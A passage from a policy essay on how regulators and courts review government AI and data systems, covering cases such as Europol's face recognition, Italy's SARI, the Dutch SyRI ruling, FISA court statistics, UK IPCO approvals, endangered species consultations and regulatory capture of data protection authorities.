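The old system was still running, so Europol was using an older model to generate leads from pictures that did not meet its current quality requirements. The EDPS also found that the new system's logs recorded neither the match scores nor the order of the candidates. By default, the system kept only the last 250,000 log entries instead of those from the last three years. Europol may have collected the scores separately for a pilot, but the system still had no cap 18 months after the opinion.

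The length of the list matters because nearly everyone on it is the wrong person. If the person sought appears once among the 50 candidates, each search shows reviewers 49 other people, and 100 searches show 4,900. A cap of 20 would reduce that to 1,900, but would omit the right person whenever the software ranked them 21st or lower. The pilot was supposed to measure how often that would happen.

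Human review limits the harm, because a face on the list becomes a lead only if reviewers select it, and the inspectors raised no specific issue with the work of Europol's trained reviewers. But a tired reviewer who expects a match may pick a lookalike, and a longer list contains more lookalikes.

The wording of the EDPS's requests may explain part of the difference between the two main outcomes. Europol had to exclude young children unless there was evidence that the software was accurate for them. But the protection requested for the candidate list depended on a pilot, an analysis and a later decision by Europol, and the software kept showing 50 faces until Europol made that decision.

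After the inspection, the EDPS issued 29 recommendations, which also covered Europol's use of the Schengen database and its data exchanges with foreign authorities and companies. The published summary mentions no ban or fine. So when Europol neglected its advice on the candidate list, the EDPS responded only with further recommendations, although it had warned in 2023 that the missing limit could breach the law.

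In November 2025 the EDPS told Computer Weekly that it could not comment on the NEC software while preparing its report. It published the summary in 2026, with the product's name blacked out.

Europol's longer record may be better than this inspection suggests. In 2025 the EDPS stopped following up on its inspections from 2017 to 2019, citing Europol's high rate of implementation, and left the remaining actions to Europol. By then it had been following up on the earliest of those inspections for about eight years.

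### Italy's SARI Real Time

The Italian police have two versions of a face recognition system called SARI. SARI Enterprise searches a police database for a face from a still picture. In 2018 the Garante raised no objection to it, reasoning that it merely automated a search officers already made by hand. SARI Real Time was designed to scan the faces of everyone who passed a group of cameras and compare them with a watch list of up to 10,000 people.

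The interior ministry consulted the Garante before using the live version, and in March 2021 the Garante gave an unfavorable opinion. It found that no Italian law authorised this use of biometric data, and that the provisions the ministry cited were not specific enough. It also objected that the system would have to process the face of every passer-by, including people at political demonstrations, to find the few on the list. The ministry planned to delete the data on everyone else immediately, but only after the software had analysed their faces.

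SARI Real Time was not yet active, and no public evidence shows that the police ever put it into service. The Garante published its opinion in April 2021, so members of parliament could read it before they suspended facial recognition cameras in public places that December. The effects of the opinion, the publicity and the suspension are impossible to separate, but the first obstacle was the lack of a law authorising the system.

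The government could remove that obstacle by decree, as it did with the police decree of August 2026. The Garante's objection had delayed the system by at least five years and led to a public debate in Italy, a substantial result for an advisory opinion. But it did not settle whether the police should have such a system.

### The Dutch system SyRI

In 2014 the Dutch government drafted a decree with detailed rules for SyRI (System Risk Indication), which linked records from several public bodies to find people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. The government's advisers objected while it was still writing this legal basis for the system.

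The Dutch data protection authority criticised the draft that February. The Council of State, which advises the government on legislation, objected that the list of permitted data was so broad that it was hard to think of any personal information it left out. The government answered that each project would use only the data it needed. The final decree still allowed 17 categories of data, including people's work, taxes, debts, housing, education and health insurance.

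The advisers could not stop the decree. They also reviewed rules rather than a finished model, so they could not check which combinations of data would mark someone as a risk.

On 5 February 2020, the District Court of The Hague ruled that the SyRI legislation violated the right to private life under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. The government had not disclosed the risk model or its indicators, so neither the judges nor the people affected could check how SyRI worked. The court also saw a risk of discrimination, because the authorities had used SyRI in poorer neighborhoods. It declared the legislation non-binding, and the government did not appeal.

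The judges shared the advisers' 2014 concern about how much data the system could use, but they also gave heavy weight to its secrecy, so they did not simply enforce the advice. Civil society groups, a trade union and two writers had to sue to obtain the ruling, which came more than five years after the decree. By then the authorities had used SyRI in only a few local projects, so the delay harmed fewer people than Australia's Robodebt scheme did.

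### The West Midlands ethics committee

West Midlands Police, an English force, and its elected Police and Crime Commissioner set up a data ethics committee in 2019 to review data science projects. The committee is not a regulator and has no legal power over the force. Its members, who work in fields such as law and computing, can advise the chief constable to approve a project, approve it with minor or major changes, reject it or provide more information. The chief constable makes the decision.

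The committee publishes its papers and minutes, so outsiders can follow many proposals over several meetings. For a 2024 report, Marion Oswald, a law professor who chaired the committee, and her colleagues studied its work through its documents and interviews with people involved. This method can show how members' questions changed a proposal. However, Oswald was studying her own committee, and the people interviewed may have had an interest in its reputation.

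Counting the committee's approvals, requested changes and rejections would measure its advice, which can differ from what officers later use. For example, if the committee asks for major changes to a project and the force drops it a year later, the minutes may not show whether the force dropped it because of the advice or a tight budget. The researchers identified weaknesses, including in the feedback the committee received on how projects developed after its review.

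The committee's papers did expose one serious failure. The force led a Home Office-funded project to predict who would commit a first violent offense with a gun or knife. In 2020 its developers told the committee that they had found a coding error in the training data. *WIRED* reported that the model's accuracy, which had seemed to be as high as 75 percent, fell below 20 percent once the developers corrected the error. Work on that version stopped.

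The developers found the error themselves, but the committee required them to report it and put the report on the public record. A regulator could do the same for the housing model by requiring the ministry to return with its test results before launch.

### What companies do

Companies also change their plans after talking to a regulator. In June 2024 the Irish Data Protection Commission asked Meta to postpone training its models on Europeans' public posts, and Meta agreed. It went ahead the following May with clearer notices and an easier way to object. In August 2024 the commission took X to the Irish High Court for using posts to train its chatbot Grok, and X agreed to stop using the disputed data.

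This evidence covers only companies. Meta and X risk fines of up to 4 percent of their worldwide turnover, while many ministries face small fines or none. A company also cannot write its own legal basis, the way the Dutch government did for SyRI.

### When advice worked

The regulators succeeded most clearly when the deploying body lacked a secure legal basis. Safeguards cannot fix that, so the Italian interior ministry could not answer the Garante by promising to delete data sooner. A dispute about the right number of candidates leaves far more room for argument. The housing ministry would probably have a law that allows it to investigate fraud, so a regulator would have to argue about the skewed training records instead. That argument is harder to win, and lawmakers can remove even a good legal objection by changing the law, as they did for Europol in 2022.

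Corrective powers help if the deploying body expects the regulator to use them. The EDPS could have taken formal action over both the 2021 models and the candidate list. In 2021, Europol's management board was already worried about an order to destroy data, but there is no sign of a similar threat over the list. The Dutch data protection authority could not use its powers to overrule a decree.

Publishing advice has a less direct effect. The Dutch government kept SyRI's broad list of data despite public criticism, and Europol halted its models when few outsiders knew about them. But others can use published advice. Italian lawmakers had the Garante's opinion when they debated facial recognition, and the groups that sued over SyRI could cite official warnings from 2014.

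A later inspection cannot make a body follow advice either, but without one the regulator may not know that its advice has failed. The July 2025 visit would have been more effective if the opinion had already set out what would happen without a cap. For the housing model, a regulator could write that the ministry may not suspend payments based on a score until it shows that the model wrongly flags single parents no more often than other households. If the ministry then delayed the test, claimants would keep receiving their payments.

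These conclusions rest on a few cases that differ in many ways, so they are reasonable explanations rather than measured effects. In the Europol cases, the regulator also deals with the same agency every year and can send inspectors to its headquarters. A ministry that consults its data protection authority once in a decade may behave differently.

### Which cases become known

The documented cases are a biased sample. Journalists and campaigners look for scandals, and they request documents about police surveillance more often than about software that schedules hospital appointments. Regulators inspect where they expect problems. If a ministry fixes its model after a phone call from the regulator, there may be no document to request.

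This selection can make advice look much less effective than it is. Suppose, for illustration, that regulators give 100 opinions, and deploying bodies follow 70 and ignore 30. If outsiders hear about 2 of the 70 and 10 of the 30, advice will seem to have been followed in only 2 of the 12 cases they know about, or 17 percent, when the true rate is 70 percent.

Selection can also make advice look more effective than it is, because a regulator may prefer to publicize its successes and a body that ignores advice has no reason to announce it. Until the EDPS published its inspection summary, it was publicly known that Europol had excluded young children from its face recognition system, but not that the cap was missing, so someone who judged the consultation in 2024 would have been too optimistic.

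Secrecy makes both errors harder to correct. Europol told Computer Weekly that criminals could benefit from details in its impact assessments. That may be true of a system's technical weaknesses, but Europol could disclose whether it had set a cap without revealing how to evade the software. Two years after giving its opinions, a regulator could pick a random sample of them, check each system and publish how many recommendations the deploying bodies had followed. Even 30 opinions chosen this way would give a better estimate of how often advice is followed than a larger collection of scandals.

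## Whether approval becomes routine

A regulator may approve a risky plan without much scrutiny. A high approval rate can result from this kind of rubber-stamping, as critics often infer, or from ministries submitting good plans.

### Two reviewers with similar refusal rates

Suppose a country's ministries plan 100 AI systems in a year, and 20 of them are risky. The reviewer has a reputation for finding problems, so the ministries drop 15 of the risky systems and submit the other 85 plans. The reviewer refuses four of the five remaining risky plans and misses one. In a second country with the same 100 plans, the reviewer is lax, so the ministries submit them all. The reviewer refuses five risky plans and approves the other 15 risky ones.

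| | Feared reviewer | Lax reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Plans submitted | 85 | 100 |
| Risky plans submitted | 5 | 20 |
| Plans refused | 4 | 5 |
| Refusal rate | 4.7% | 5% |
| Risky systems approved | 1 | 15 |

The lax reviewer looks slightly stricter than the feared one if judged by refusal rates alone. How to interpret the rate also depends on why ministries hold plans back from review. If they had launched the 15 risky systems without telling the feared reviewer, it would still have received 85 plans and refused 4.7 percent of them, but 16 risky systems would be running instead of one.

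Other records could help tell the two reviewers apart:

- Modifications are changes the reviewer obtains before approval, such as a fairer training sample for the housing model. A ministry can inflate their number by asking for more than it needs and then giving up the excess.
- Withdrawals count if the ministry gave up a plan because the reviewer objected, but not if it ran out of money.
- The reviewer's questions show how deeply it looked. Asking how investigators had picked their cases could expose the bias against single parents, while asking for a missing date could not.
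- Failures after launch are the most direct evidence, but they take time to appear and someone has to look for them.

An auditor could look for such failures in a random sample of 30 approved systems from each country. If the auditor recognized every risky system, they would find about five on average in the lax reviewer's sample and most likely none in the feared reviewer's.

### The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court

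The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court decides whether US agencies may wiretap or search people for foreign intelligence. Its approval is binding, and it usually hears only the government's side. The U.S. Department of Justice (2026) reported that in 2025 the court approved all 250 final applications that included electronic surveillance and modified eight of them.

A second count in the same report, from the administrative office of the federal courts, looks much less like rubber-stamping. It covers 257 proposed applications for surveillance, searches or both.

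| Outcome in 2025 | Applications | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Granted as proposed | 157 | 61% |
| Modified | 82 | 32% |
| Denied in part | 15 | 6% |
| Denied in full | 3 | 1% |

The counts differ mainly because the government normally has to show the court a draft application at least seven days before it wants a decision. Walton (2013), then the court's presiding judge, described to Congress what happens during that week. A court staff lawyer checks the draft, often telephones the Justice Department with questions, and writes an analysis for the judge that lists any weaknesses. The judge then indicates whether approval is likely. The government can add facts, narrow the request, ask for a hearing or give up. Since it rarely files a final application that it expects to lose, the approval rate for final applications would be close to 100 percent even with a demanding judge.

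Walton also gave Congress the court's first count of such changes. From July to September 2013, 24.4 percent of the matters submitted changed substantively because of the court's questions or actions, not counting corrections of typing errors. Walton believed those three months were typical but conceded that deciding whether a change is substantial, and whether the court alone caused it, can be a judgment call. The law professor Stephen Vladeck told CIO, a technology magazine, that the data were "practically useless without a deeper sense of the nature of the push back".

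The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts now defines modifications more clearly. They can include a shorter authorization, a different description of the target, stricter rules for handling collected data, or a new duty to report to the court. These changes vary widely in importance. A reporting duty leaves the surveillance in place, whereas a partial denial can remove a person or a phone from it. The office's count omits some of the court's influence because it excludes cases in which the government only added facts to its application.

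The court modified or at least partly denied 26 percent of the surveillance and search applications it decided in 2024 (79 of 307) and 39 percent in 2025. The share may have risen because the judges became stricter or because the government submitted weaker drafts. The drafts are secret, so the public cannot check. James Boasberg, a former judge of the court, rejected the charge of rubber-stamping and said that about 20 percent of applications need changes before approval, according to Law360.

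The court is a fairly close comparison for the AI Act's rules on live facial recognition. In both cases, authorities need permission for a particular search, and a judge can ask why they suspect this person or need that camera. A reviewer of the housing model, however, would need test results and someone able to interpret them, because the facts about one household would not show whether the model wrongly flags single parents more often than others.

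An AI regulator could also hear from opponents. The surveillance court can appoint outside advisers, and must consider doing so when an application raises a novel or significant legal question. That court and its appeals court made seven such appointments in 2024. A data protection authority could invite a claimants' group to comment on every fraud model, because most of the file would not have to be secret.

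### The UK's judicial commissioners

British police and intelligence agencies need two approvals to use their most intrusive powers, an arrangement known as the "double lock". A minister or senior officer first approves the warrant. A judicial commissioner then reviews that decision and, except in urgent cases, must agree before the warrant can take effect.

The latest figures come from the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office, whose staff support the commissioners. Its *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025) lists 13 refusals in 2024. The categories in which a commissioner could refuse total about 7,200 applications, which gives a refusal rate of about 0.2 percent. Commissioners refused one of 3,059 applications to intercept communications and eight of 3,036 to hack into devices. They refused a larger share of requests to retain confidential material between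 lawyers and their clients, three of 144.

The commissioners also sought clarification from outside their office in 93 cases, and approved most of these applications once the agency had supplied enough information or revised them. Refusals and these queries together make up at most about 1.5 percent of applications. The 25-fold difference between the American court's figures and the British ones is not a measure of relative strictness, because the American figures include changes to early drafts, whereas a minister or senior officer has already approved a British warrant before a commissioner sees it. IPCO's totals are consistent with officials having corrected weak applications by then, but also with the commissioners asking too little.

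The office's figures on communications data are more informative. Communications data show who contacted whom, when and where, but not what they said. Specialist staff at IPCO, rather than a judge, decide most police requests for this data.

| Decisions on communications data | 2020 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Authorized | 199,482 (89.3%) | 291,345 (90.9%) |
| Returned for rework | 23,596 (10.6%) | 29,129 (9.1%) |
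| Rejected | 244 (0.11%) | 65 (0.02%) |
| Total | 223,322 | 320,539 |

IPCO's rejections fell by almost three quarters while the number of decisions grew by more than 40 percent. In 2024, its staff still returned about one in 11 applications, and applicants withdrew another 8,558. Rejections alone therefore understate IPCO's resistance, most of which took the form of returned applications.

IPCO also publishes the reasons for returns, and some are substantive. The most common reason in 2024 was that the applicant had not shown why the data were necessary. Staff gave this reason 8,320 times, up from 4,471 in 2023, and cited proportionality 5,710 times. They also cited problems with dates or times 4,752 times, and a box wrongly ticked or left blank 4,704 times. Correcting a date can prevent the police from seeing the wrong person's calls, but it does not test whether they should have the data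 at all.

IPCO regards the returns as evidence that its scrutiny has stayed consistent, although it is judging its own work. It has to process about 900 communications data applications a day and expected that number to rise by another 8 to 9 percent in 2025. Its budget for 2025/26 is about 4 percent lower than the year before. IPCO warned that further cuts could lead to fewer or shallower inspections, or slower answers to the police. A regulator that had to approve every government scoring tool could face the same choice between less scrutiny and slower answers, with much longer files to review.

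The office combines advance approval with inspections, which can reveal that an agency misused a power after receiving permission. It carried out 393 inspections in 2024. It has also defined which uses of AI fall within its remit and given inspectors a framework for identifying them. Its panel of technology experts helped with that work and joined several inspections. An AI regulator would need similar experts, because a lawyer may not notice that a model's test sample is too small.

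The double lock also limits commissioners to reviewing the minister's decision on the principles courts use to judge whether a public decision is lawful, so they do not simply substitute their own preference. An AI regulator with that kind of veto could stop an unlawful or unreasonable fraud model but might have to approve a mediocre one.

### Consultation on endangered species

Section 7 of the US Endangered Species Act resembles Article 36 of the GDPR more closely than surveillance warrants do. A federal agency must consult a wildlife agency before it builds, funds or permits a project that may affect a protected species. The Fish and Wildlife Service handles most land and freshwater species, and the National Marine Fisheries Service handles marine species and fish such as salmon. As under Article 36, the agency that wants the project makes the first assessment. If it concludes that the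 project will have no effect on protected species, it does not have to consult anyone.

Consultation usually starts informally and ends there if the wildlife agency agrees that harm is unlikely. Otherwise, the wildlife agency writes a biological opinion on whether the project would jeopardize the species' survival or damage habitat the government has designated as critical. If the agency expects either, it must suggest any alternatives that would avoid the problem.

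In 2015, Jacob Malcom and Ya-Wei Li of the conservation group Defenders of Wildlife published a study of all 88,290 consultations that the Fish and Wildlife Service recorded from January 2008 to April 2015. Li summarized the results for Congress in *Testimony of Ya-Wei Li* (2017). Of these consultations, 6,829 became formal, and two of those ended with a finding of jeopardy. One concerned fire retardants in national forests, and the other a California water project that threatened a small fish, the delta smelt. Both projects eventually went ahead, so no project was stopped by a jeopardy finding.

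The Service used to find jeopardy much more often. An earlier study covered 73,560 consultations from 1987 to 1991, of which about 2,000 were formal. The consultations produced 350 jeopardy findings, and section 7 blocked or ended 18 projects. Two consultations accounted for 63 percent of the findings, which makes the later decline look steeper than it was. But even without those two, about 130 findings remain, compared with two in the later and longer period.

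Li offered several explanations for the small number of findings. Agencies may have learned to plan less harmful projects, partly by talking to the Service early. In HeraldNet's *This study just undermined a huge myth about the Endangered Species Act*, Li added that both sides may have become better at negotiating changes before a formal finding. In either case, the small number would be a success. But the Service may also have become more lenient under budget cuts, a growing workload and political pressure. Li told Congress it was hard to believe that better planning explained every case, since some projects were highly controversial and their sponsors cared mainly about finishing them. Defenders of Wildlife's *New analysis dispels myths about the Endangered Species Act* (2015) quotes Li's complaint that the Service had "virtually ceased" finding that projects threatened a species' survival.

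Malcom and Li also argued that the rarity of jeopardy findings and the short reviews, with a median of 62 days for formal consultations, countered many complaints about the burden on developers. Weiland, Glen and colleagues (2016) replied in *Analysis of data on endangered species consultations* that the data did not measure economic effects. The law firm Nossaman, whose attorneys helped write the reply, explained that a short formal review can still be expensive. The Service also decides when the formal stage begins, so it can settle much of the dispute beforehand. The lawyers were right that the 62-day median is a poor measure of cost. Two jeopardy findings in 88,290 consultations are also a poor measure of how much protection the species received, because both figures depend on negotiations that the database does not describe.

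The National Marine Fisheries Service's records allow a comparison between an agency's assessment of its own project and an outside expert's. *Novel data show expert wildlife agencies are important to endangered species protection* (Evans, Malcom and Li, 2019) examined the service's consultations from 2000 to mid-2017. In 72 of 4,934 formal consultations, or 1.5 percent, the service found that the project would jeopardize a species' survival. In 22 consultations, it reached this finding after the agency behind the project had concluded that the project would not harm the species. Every project could still go ahead if its sponsors adopted the alternatives the service proposed.

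Those 22 cases are stronger evidence that review is useful than any approval rate, because they show errors that self-assessment would probably have missed. Evans and colleagues assumed that the fisheries service was right whenever the two disagreed, and conceded that this may not always be true. Regulators could collect similar evidence for AI by recording the ministry's risk rating before they assess the system themselves. If the housing ministry rated the risk of wrongful suspension as low and the regulator then found the skewed records, the disagreement would show what the outside review had added.

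The two wildlife agencies apply the same law, yet the fisheries service found jeopardy about 50 times as often in its formal consultations. Part of the gap may come from the species and projects they handle. For example, in a study of 4,048 opinions on fish from both agencies, covering 2005 to 2009, about 7 percent were jeopardy findings. The depth of review may matter too. *Same law, diverging practice* found that the agencies' consultation documents differed in completeness, which biologists blamed on a lack of time and money.

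The comparison with AI has limits. Both wildlife agencies belong to federal departments, so they are less independent than a European data protection authority. Biologists can also often draw on decades of research about a species, while a new AI model may have been tested only by its developers.

### How advice can become nearly decisive

A biological opinion is formally advice, but in *Bennett v. Spear* (1997) the US Supreme Court explained why an agency can seldom risk ignoring it. The Fish and Wildlife Service had concluded that an irrigation project on the border of Oregon and California would jeopardize two species of fish, and recommended minimum water levels in two reservoirs. Ranchers and irrigation districts, who would have received less water, sued. The government argued that their real complaint was against the Bureau of Reclamation, which ran the project and made the final decision.

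The Court unanimously let the ranchers sue over the opinion itself. It found that the supposedly advisory document had a "powerful coercive effect" on the bureau, for two reasons. An agency that rejects an opinion must give its reasons, which is hard for engineers who are not experts on fish. The opinion also comes with a statement that works like a permit. If the agency follows the statement's conditions, the law protects it from penalties for killing or harming protected animals during the project. Otherwise, the agency and its employees risk civil and criminal penalties, including prison.

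Owen (2013), in *Critical Habitat and the Challenge of Regulating Small Harms*, writes that agencies rarely proceed with a project when a wildlife agency predicts that it would jeopardize a protected species, although in theory they may. Much of the negotiation over changes to the project happens before the wildlife agency issues its opinion.

Article 36 of the GDPR has neither feature. Lawmakers could add a duty to explain with little risk. If the ministry had to explain in writing why it kept the skewed training records, a judge could examine its reasons, and the minister might prefer to pay for a new sample.

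Immunity would be more dangerous, although it would give ministries a strong incentive to submit their plans and accept the regulator's conditions. If the regulator overlooked the skewed records, the ministry could use the regulator's approval as a defense against claims from families whose support it had wrongly suspended, so a careless review would do more harm than no review. If lawmakers wanted to reward compliance, they could reduce fines for a ministry that followed the advice without limiting claimants' right to compensation.

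### Whether a veto makes approval more routine

The effect of binding force is hard to isolate, because the regimes count different things and review different kinds of decisions.

| Review | Legal force | Adverse decisions | Recorded changes or queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| US surveillance court, 2025 | Binding | 7% denied in full or part | 32% modified |
| UK judicial commissioners, 2024 | Binding | 0.2% refused | About 1% queried |
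| UK communications data, 2024 | Binding | 0.02% rejected | 9% returned |
| Fish and Wildlife Service, formal opinions, 2008–15 | Advisory, but nearly decisive | 0.03% jeopardy | No count |
| National Marine Fisheries Service, formal opinions, 2000–17 | Advisory, but nearly decisive | 1.5% jeopardy | No count |

Approval rates differ so much among reviewers with similar powers that legal force cannot be the main explanation. The wildlife agencies are the best example, since their opinions have the same legal effect. Advice from a reviewer without a veto can also lead to serious scrutiny, as it did when Europol halted its machine learning models in 2021.

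A veto can still change how reviewers behave, in two opposite ways. It gives a reviewer leverage, because an agency that needs a signature has to answer the reviewer's questions. This leverage probably contributed a lot to the changes to American surveillance applications. But a veto also makes objecting riskier for the reviewer. To object to a minister's favorite project, a reviewer with a veto has to stop it and take the blame, whereas an adviser can criticize it and leave the decision to the minister. A timid reviewer may therefore approve a plan that it would have criticized as an adviser.

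Reluctance to object could explain the decline in the Fish and Wildlife Service's jeopardy findings, since the Supreme Court confirmed the force of the agency's opinions between the two studies. But budgets and planning methods also changed, and the fisheries service's rate of jeopardy findings stayed roughly constant from 2000 to 2017. A reviewer whose opinions are nearly decisive therefore does not necessarily become reluctant to object.

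Workload is a more plausible cause of routine approval. Under an authorization rule, the regulator has to decide on every submission, even when most are harmless, as Sweden's licensing board found. A regulator that only advises can read the worrying submissions closely and let the deadline pass on the others. A regulator with a veto could gain some of that freedom if lawmakers limited the veto to a short list of uses, such as benefit fraud scoring, and let the regulator return poor submissions without starting the deadline.

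In 2004, France replaced the CNIL's near-veto over police files with a published opinion. The reform might provide a direct test of whether the CNIL's scrutiny weakened, but this would require counting the changes it obtained before and after.

Regulators of AI and personal data seldom publish how many plans changed after consultation, and the British and Finnish consultation figures do not show it. Even a simple record would help if it listed what the ministry submitted, what the regulator asked and what the ministry deployed. For the housing model, an entry with invented figures might read, "Training sample redrawn; wrongful flags of single parents fell from 12 to 5 percent." An auditor could check a real entry like this against the running system.

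## Whether governments capture their own regulators

A regulator may seldom object to government systems because it is short of time, because ministries send it good plans, or because it has come to serve the government it oversees. The last of these is called regulatory capture. Theories of capture were first developed about private industry.

### From industries to ministries

The economist George Stigler argued in "The Theory of Economic Regulation" (1971) that industries generally acquire their own regulation, and that it works mainly for their benefit. A rule that limits competition may cost each customer a few dollars a year, too little for anyone to organize against it. The same rule may be worth millions to a handful of firms, which can offer politicians money and votes in return. Stigler tested the idea on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s.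 The limits tended to be looser where many farmers owned trucks, and where railroads carried freight too far for trucks to compete much.

Claimants are in much the same position as those customers. If the housing model suspends 1,000 households a month, the other 499,000 have little reason to protest, while the ministry cares about its savings all year. But politicians run the ministry, so it does not have to win them over. The government may choose the regulator's head, propose its budget, and ask parliament to rewrite its powers or replace it. A regulator can foresee this and go easy on the ministry without being asked.

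Capture is also harder to define when the regulated party is the state, because an elected government has a better claim than a trucking company to speak for the public. If parliament passes a law that allows fraud scoring, a regulator that accepts the scoring may simply be following the law. A government can also weaken a regulator without capturing it. In 2021, Italy's government openly took away the Garante's power to impose safeguards, but the Garante could still use its remaining powers as strictly as before.

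### What counts as proof

Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, the editors of "Preventing Regulatory Capture" (2014), thought that scholars often alleged capture on thin evidence. They proposed that anyone who alleges it should show three things:

1. What the public interest requires, stated so that others can dispute it.
2. A shift in policy away from that interest and toward the interest of the regulated party.
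3. Deliberate action by the regulated party that plausibly caused a good part of the shift.

Carpenter and Moss also distinguish strong capture, which leaves the public worse off than no regulation would, from weak capture, in which regulation still does some good. A weakly captured data protection authority might question most ministries' training data but keep quiet about the prime minister's favorite project. Abolishing that authority would make claimants worse off.

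Ernesto Dal Bó's "Regulatory Capture: A Review" (2006) gives reasons to be careful with circumstantial evidence of capture, such as regulators taking jobs in the industries they oversaw. Dal Bó found limited and mixed evidence on whether regulators favor firms they hope to work for. Theory doesn't settle the question either, because an ambitious regulator might go easy on a future employer or might be demanding to prove their expertise. Some of the studies he reviewed on American utility regulators found lower consumer prices in states that elect their regulators than in states that appoint them. This suggests that the method of selection matters, although those states may differ in other ways.

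If a data protection authority receives the housing file and raises no objection to the skewed training records, its silence could have at least four explanations.

| Explanation | What happened | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Capture | A minister hinted that the regulator's head would not get a second term if the project failed | Messages or testimony, and a change in how the regulator treats ministries |
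| Understaffing | Nobody had time to ask how investigators had picked their cases | Similar oversights in files from companies |
| Shared outlook | The regulator's staff came from ministries and think about fraud as the ministry does | Leniency without any sign of pressure |
| Honest agreement | Staff examined the records and judged the ministry's correction sufficient | Written reasons that an outside expert finds sound |

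An outlook that a regulator shares with the party it regulates can do as much damage as pressure from that party. Some scholars call this "cultural capture", but under Carpenter and Moss's test it counts as capture only if the regulated party deliberately cultivated the shared outlook.

Comparing how a regulator treats ministries and companies helps to rule out understaffing as the reason for weak enforcement. Suppose a regulator used to act on 20 percent of serious complaints against either group. If the rate falls to 10 percent for both after a budget cut, a staff shortage is the likely cause. If it falls to 4 percent for ministries and stays at 20 percent for companies, a staff shortage alone does not explain the drop. The regulator could still have changed its policy for good reasons, so an investigator would also have to find out who wanted the change.

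### "Complete independence" in European law

The Court of Justice of the EU does not require proof of capture to find that a regulator lacks independence. The 1995 data protection directive required national authorities to act with "complete independence", and the Court interpreted this requirement in three cases.

In Germany, state governments oversaw the authorities that supervised private companies' use of data. Germany argued that this oversight only ensured that the authorities obeyed the law, and that in a democracy officials should answer to a minister who answers to parliament. The Court rejected the argument in 2010, reasoning that a state government might have its own interest in a company's data, for example because it had a contract with the company or wanted the records for tax or police work. An authority that knew its overseer's preferences might follow them in advance, which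 the Court called "prior compliance". Such compliance leaves hardly any evidence, so it makes sense to have a rule that prevents it. Parliament could still hold the authority accountable by defining its powers, appointing its head and requiring reports.

The Austrian case of 2012 raised the same problem more directly, because the Chancellery employed the staff of the regulator that supervised the Chancellery's use of data. But the Court did not object to paying for the regulator out of a ministry's budget. The GDPR later required a separate budget.

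Hungary removed its data protection commissioner by reorganizing the office. The commissioner's six-year term ran until September 2014, but parliament replaced the office with a new authority from January 2012, ending the term almost three years early. The government said it was free to change the institution. In April 2014 the Court agreed, but ruled that Hungary still had to respect the commissioner's term, because otherwise every regulator would work under the threat of early removal. The ruling came less than six months before the original term would have ended, too late to give the commissioner much protection, though it did warn other governments.

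### Staff shortages and ministry budgets

Inadequate funding is far easier to document than capture. FRA cites 2023 survey data in which 23 national data protection authorities reported too few staff and 20 reported insufficient funding. Interviewees in only six member states thought their authority had enough staff for its mandatory work, and interviewees in almost ten said their authority had too few IT experts. Two authorities could afford to investigate only in the capital city. Such a regulator could miss the flaw in the housing model even if nobody in government wanted it to.

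The shortages often had mundane causes. In four countries, budget officials refused an increase because they believed the data protection authority's work had not changed. Some finance ministries thought data protection slowed innovation and brought in no revenue. Justice ministries were not always hostile. Lithuania's concluded after an audit that the authority needed twice as many staff.

Still, many ministries could put pressure on a regulator if they wished. Some approve a regulator's budget while running large databases of their own, and FRA heard of a justice ministry that approves the director's leave, promotions and business trips. In another country, the authority's head cannot answer questions in parliament about its work, because the ministry it is attached to answers them. Interviewees reported less political pressure than in FRA's earlier research, and FRA did not check their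 statements. Its findings therefore document underfunding and opportunities for influence, but they do not meet the third part of Carpenter and Moss's test.

Legal officers at two authorities said they lacked the resources to open some investigations, while their managers thought the resources were sufficient. A survey of only the authorities' heads would have missed the problem.

### Britain's leniency toward public bodies

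In June 2022 the ICO began a two-year trial in which it relied on warnings, reprimands and enforcement notices for public bodies and kept fines for the most serious cases. According to Local Government Lawyer's *Information watchdog to continue with its public sector approach*, the ICO imposed £1.2 million in fines during the trial, about 95 percent less than the £23.2 million it said the total could have reached without the policy. The policy applied only to the public sector, so a general shortage of staff cannot explain the reduction.

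In *Stopping Data Breaches in Government* (2025), a letter to a Cabinet Office minister, the ICO defended the policy by arguing that fines often take resources away from front-line services. This is a good reason not to fine a hospital, because its patients would suffer. After reviewing the trial, the Information Commissioner, John Edwards, conceded that it was not a "straightforward success or failure" but kept the policy, Local Government Lawyer reports in *Information Commissioner to continue with revised public sector approach*. In November 2025 the ICO published clearer definitions of which bodies the policy covers and when it may fine them, according to its *Objective 1*.

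Critics focus on the Ministry of Defence, where an official leaked a spreadsheet in February 2022 with the details of almost 19,000 Afghans who had applied to move to Britain, many of them in danger from the Taliban. The ICO did not open a full investigation or issue a reprimand. Erdos (2025), in *The UK Information Commissioner's Office and the 2022 Afghan Relocations UK GDPR*, objected that the policy has no basis in statute and that the ICO had already used it to halve the ministry's fine for an earlier breach, to £350,000. Open Rights Group (2025) wrote to a parliamentary committee that the ICO's lack of formal action correlated strongly with a surge in data breaches. That correlation is weak evidence that leniency caused the breaches, since public bodies also hold more data each year and may have become better at reporting leaks.

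Edwards (2025) told a committee chair that the ICO was keeping the Afghan case under review and might reconsider if new information emerged. But the ICO made no notes when it decided not to investigate. Newswav's *A few unrecorded meetings and a handshake* reports that the ICO said officials could not record anything because the information was classified. Even if that is true, outsiders have no notes from the time to help them check whether the ministry asked the ICO to hold back.

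The British evidence meets the second part of the test if fines on ministries serve the public, which the ICO disputes. It does not meet the third part, because no published document shows that ministers asked for the policy. The ICO's preference for informal contact, which also shows in its dealings with Police Scotland, may simply reflect its leaders' beliefs about what works.

The UK government will soon have more influence over who leads the data protection regulator. According to the law firm CMS, Information Commissioner John Edwards stepped aside in 2026 pending an independent investigation. He then resigned, having been due to chair the Information Commission, the board-run body that will replace the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO). By 4 August the government had not said when it would fill either post, according to Jenner & Block's *The ICO at a Crossroads*.

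The secretary of state for science, innovation and technology will appoint the new body's leaders. The same minister is responsible for spreading AI through the civil service, so the government's main promoter of AI will choose who oversees how the government uses personal data. *Senior Independent Director's report*, by Wood, a member of the ICO's management board, welcomes the reform as making the regulator more robust and more clearly accountable. A board is probably harder to win over than a single commissioner, unless one minister fills every seat with like-minded people.

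### Removals in the United States

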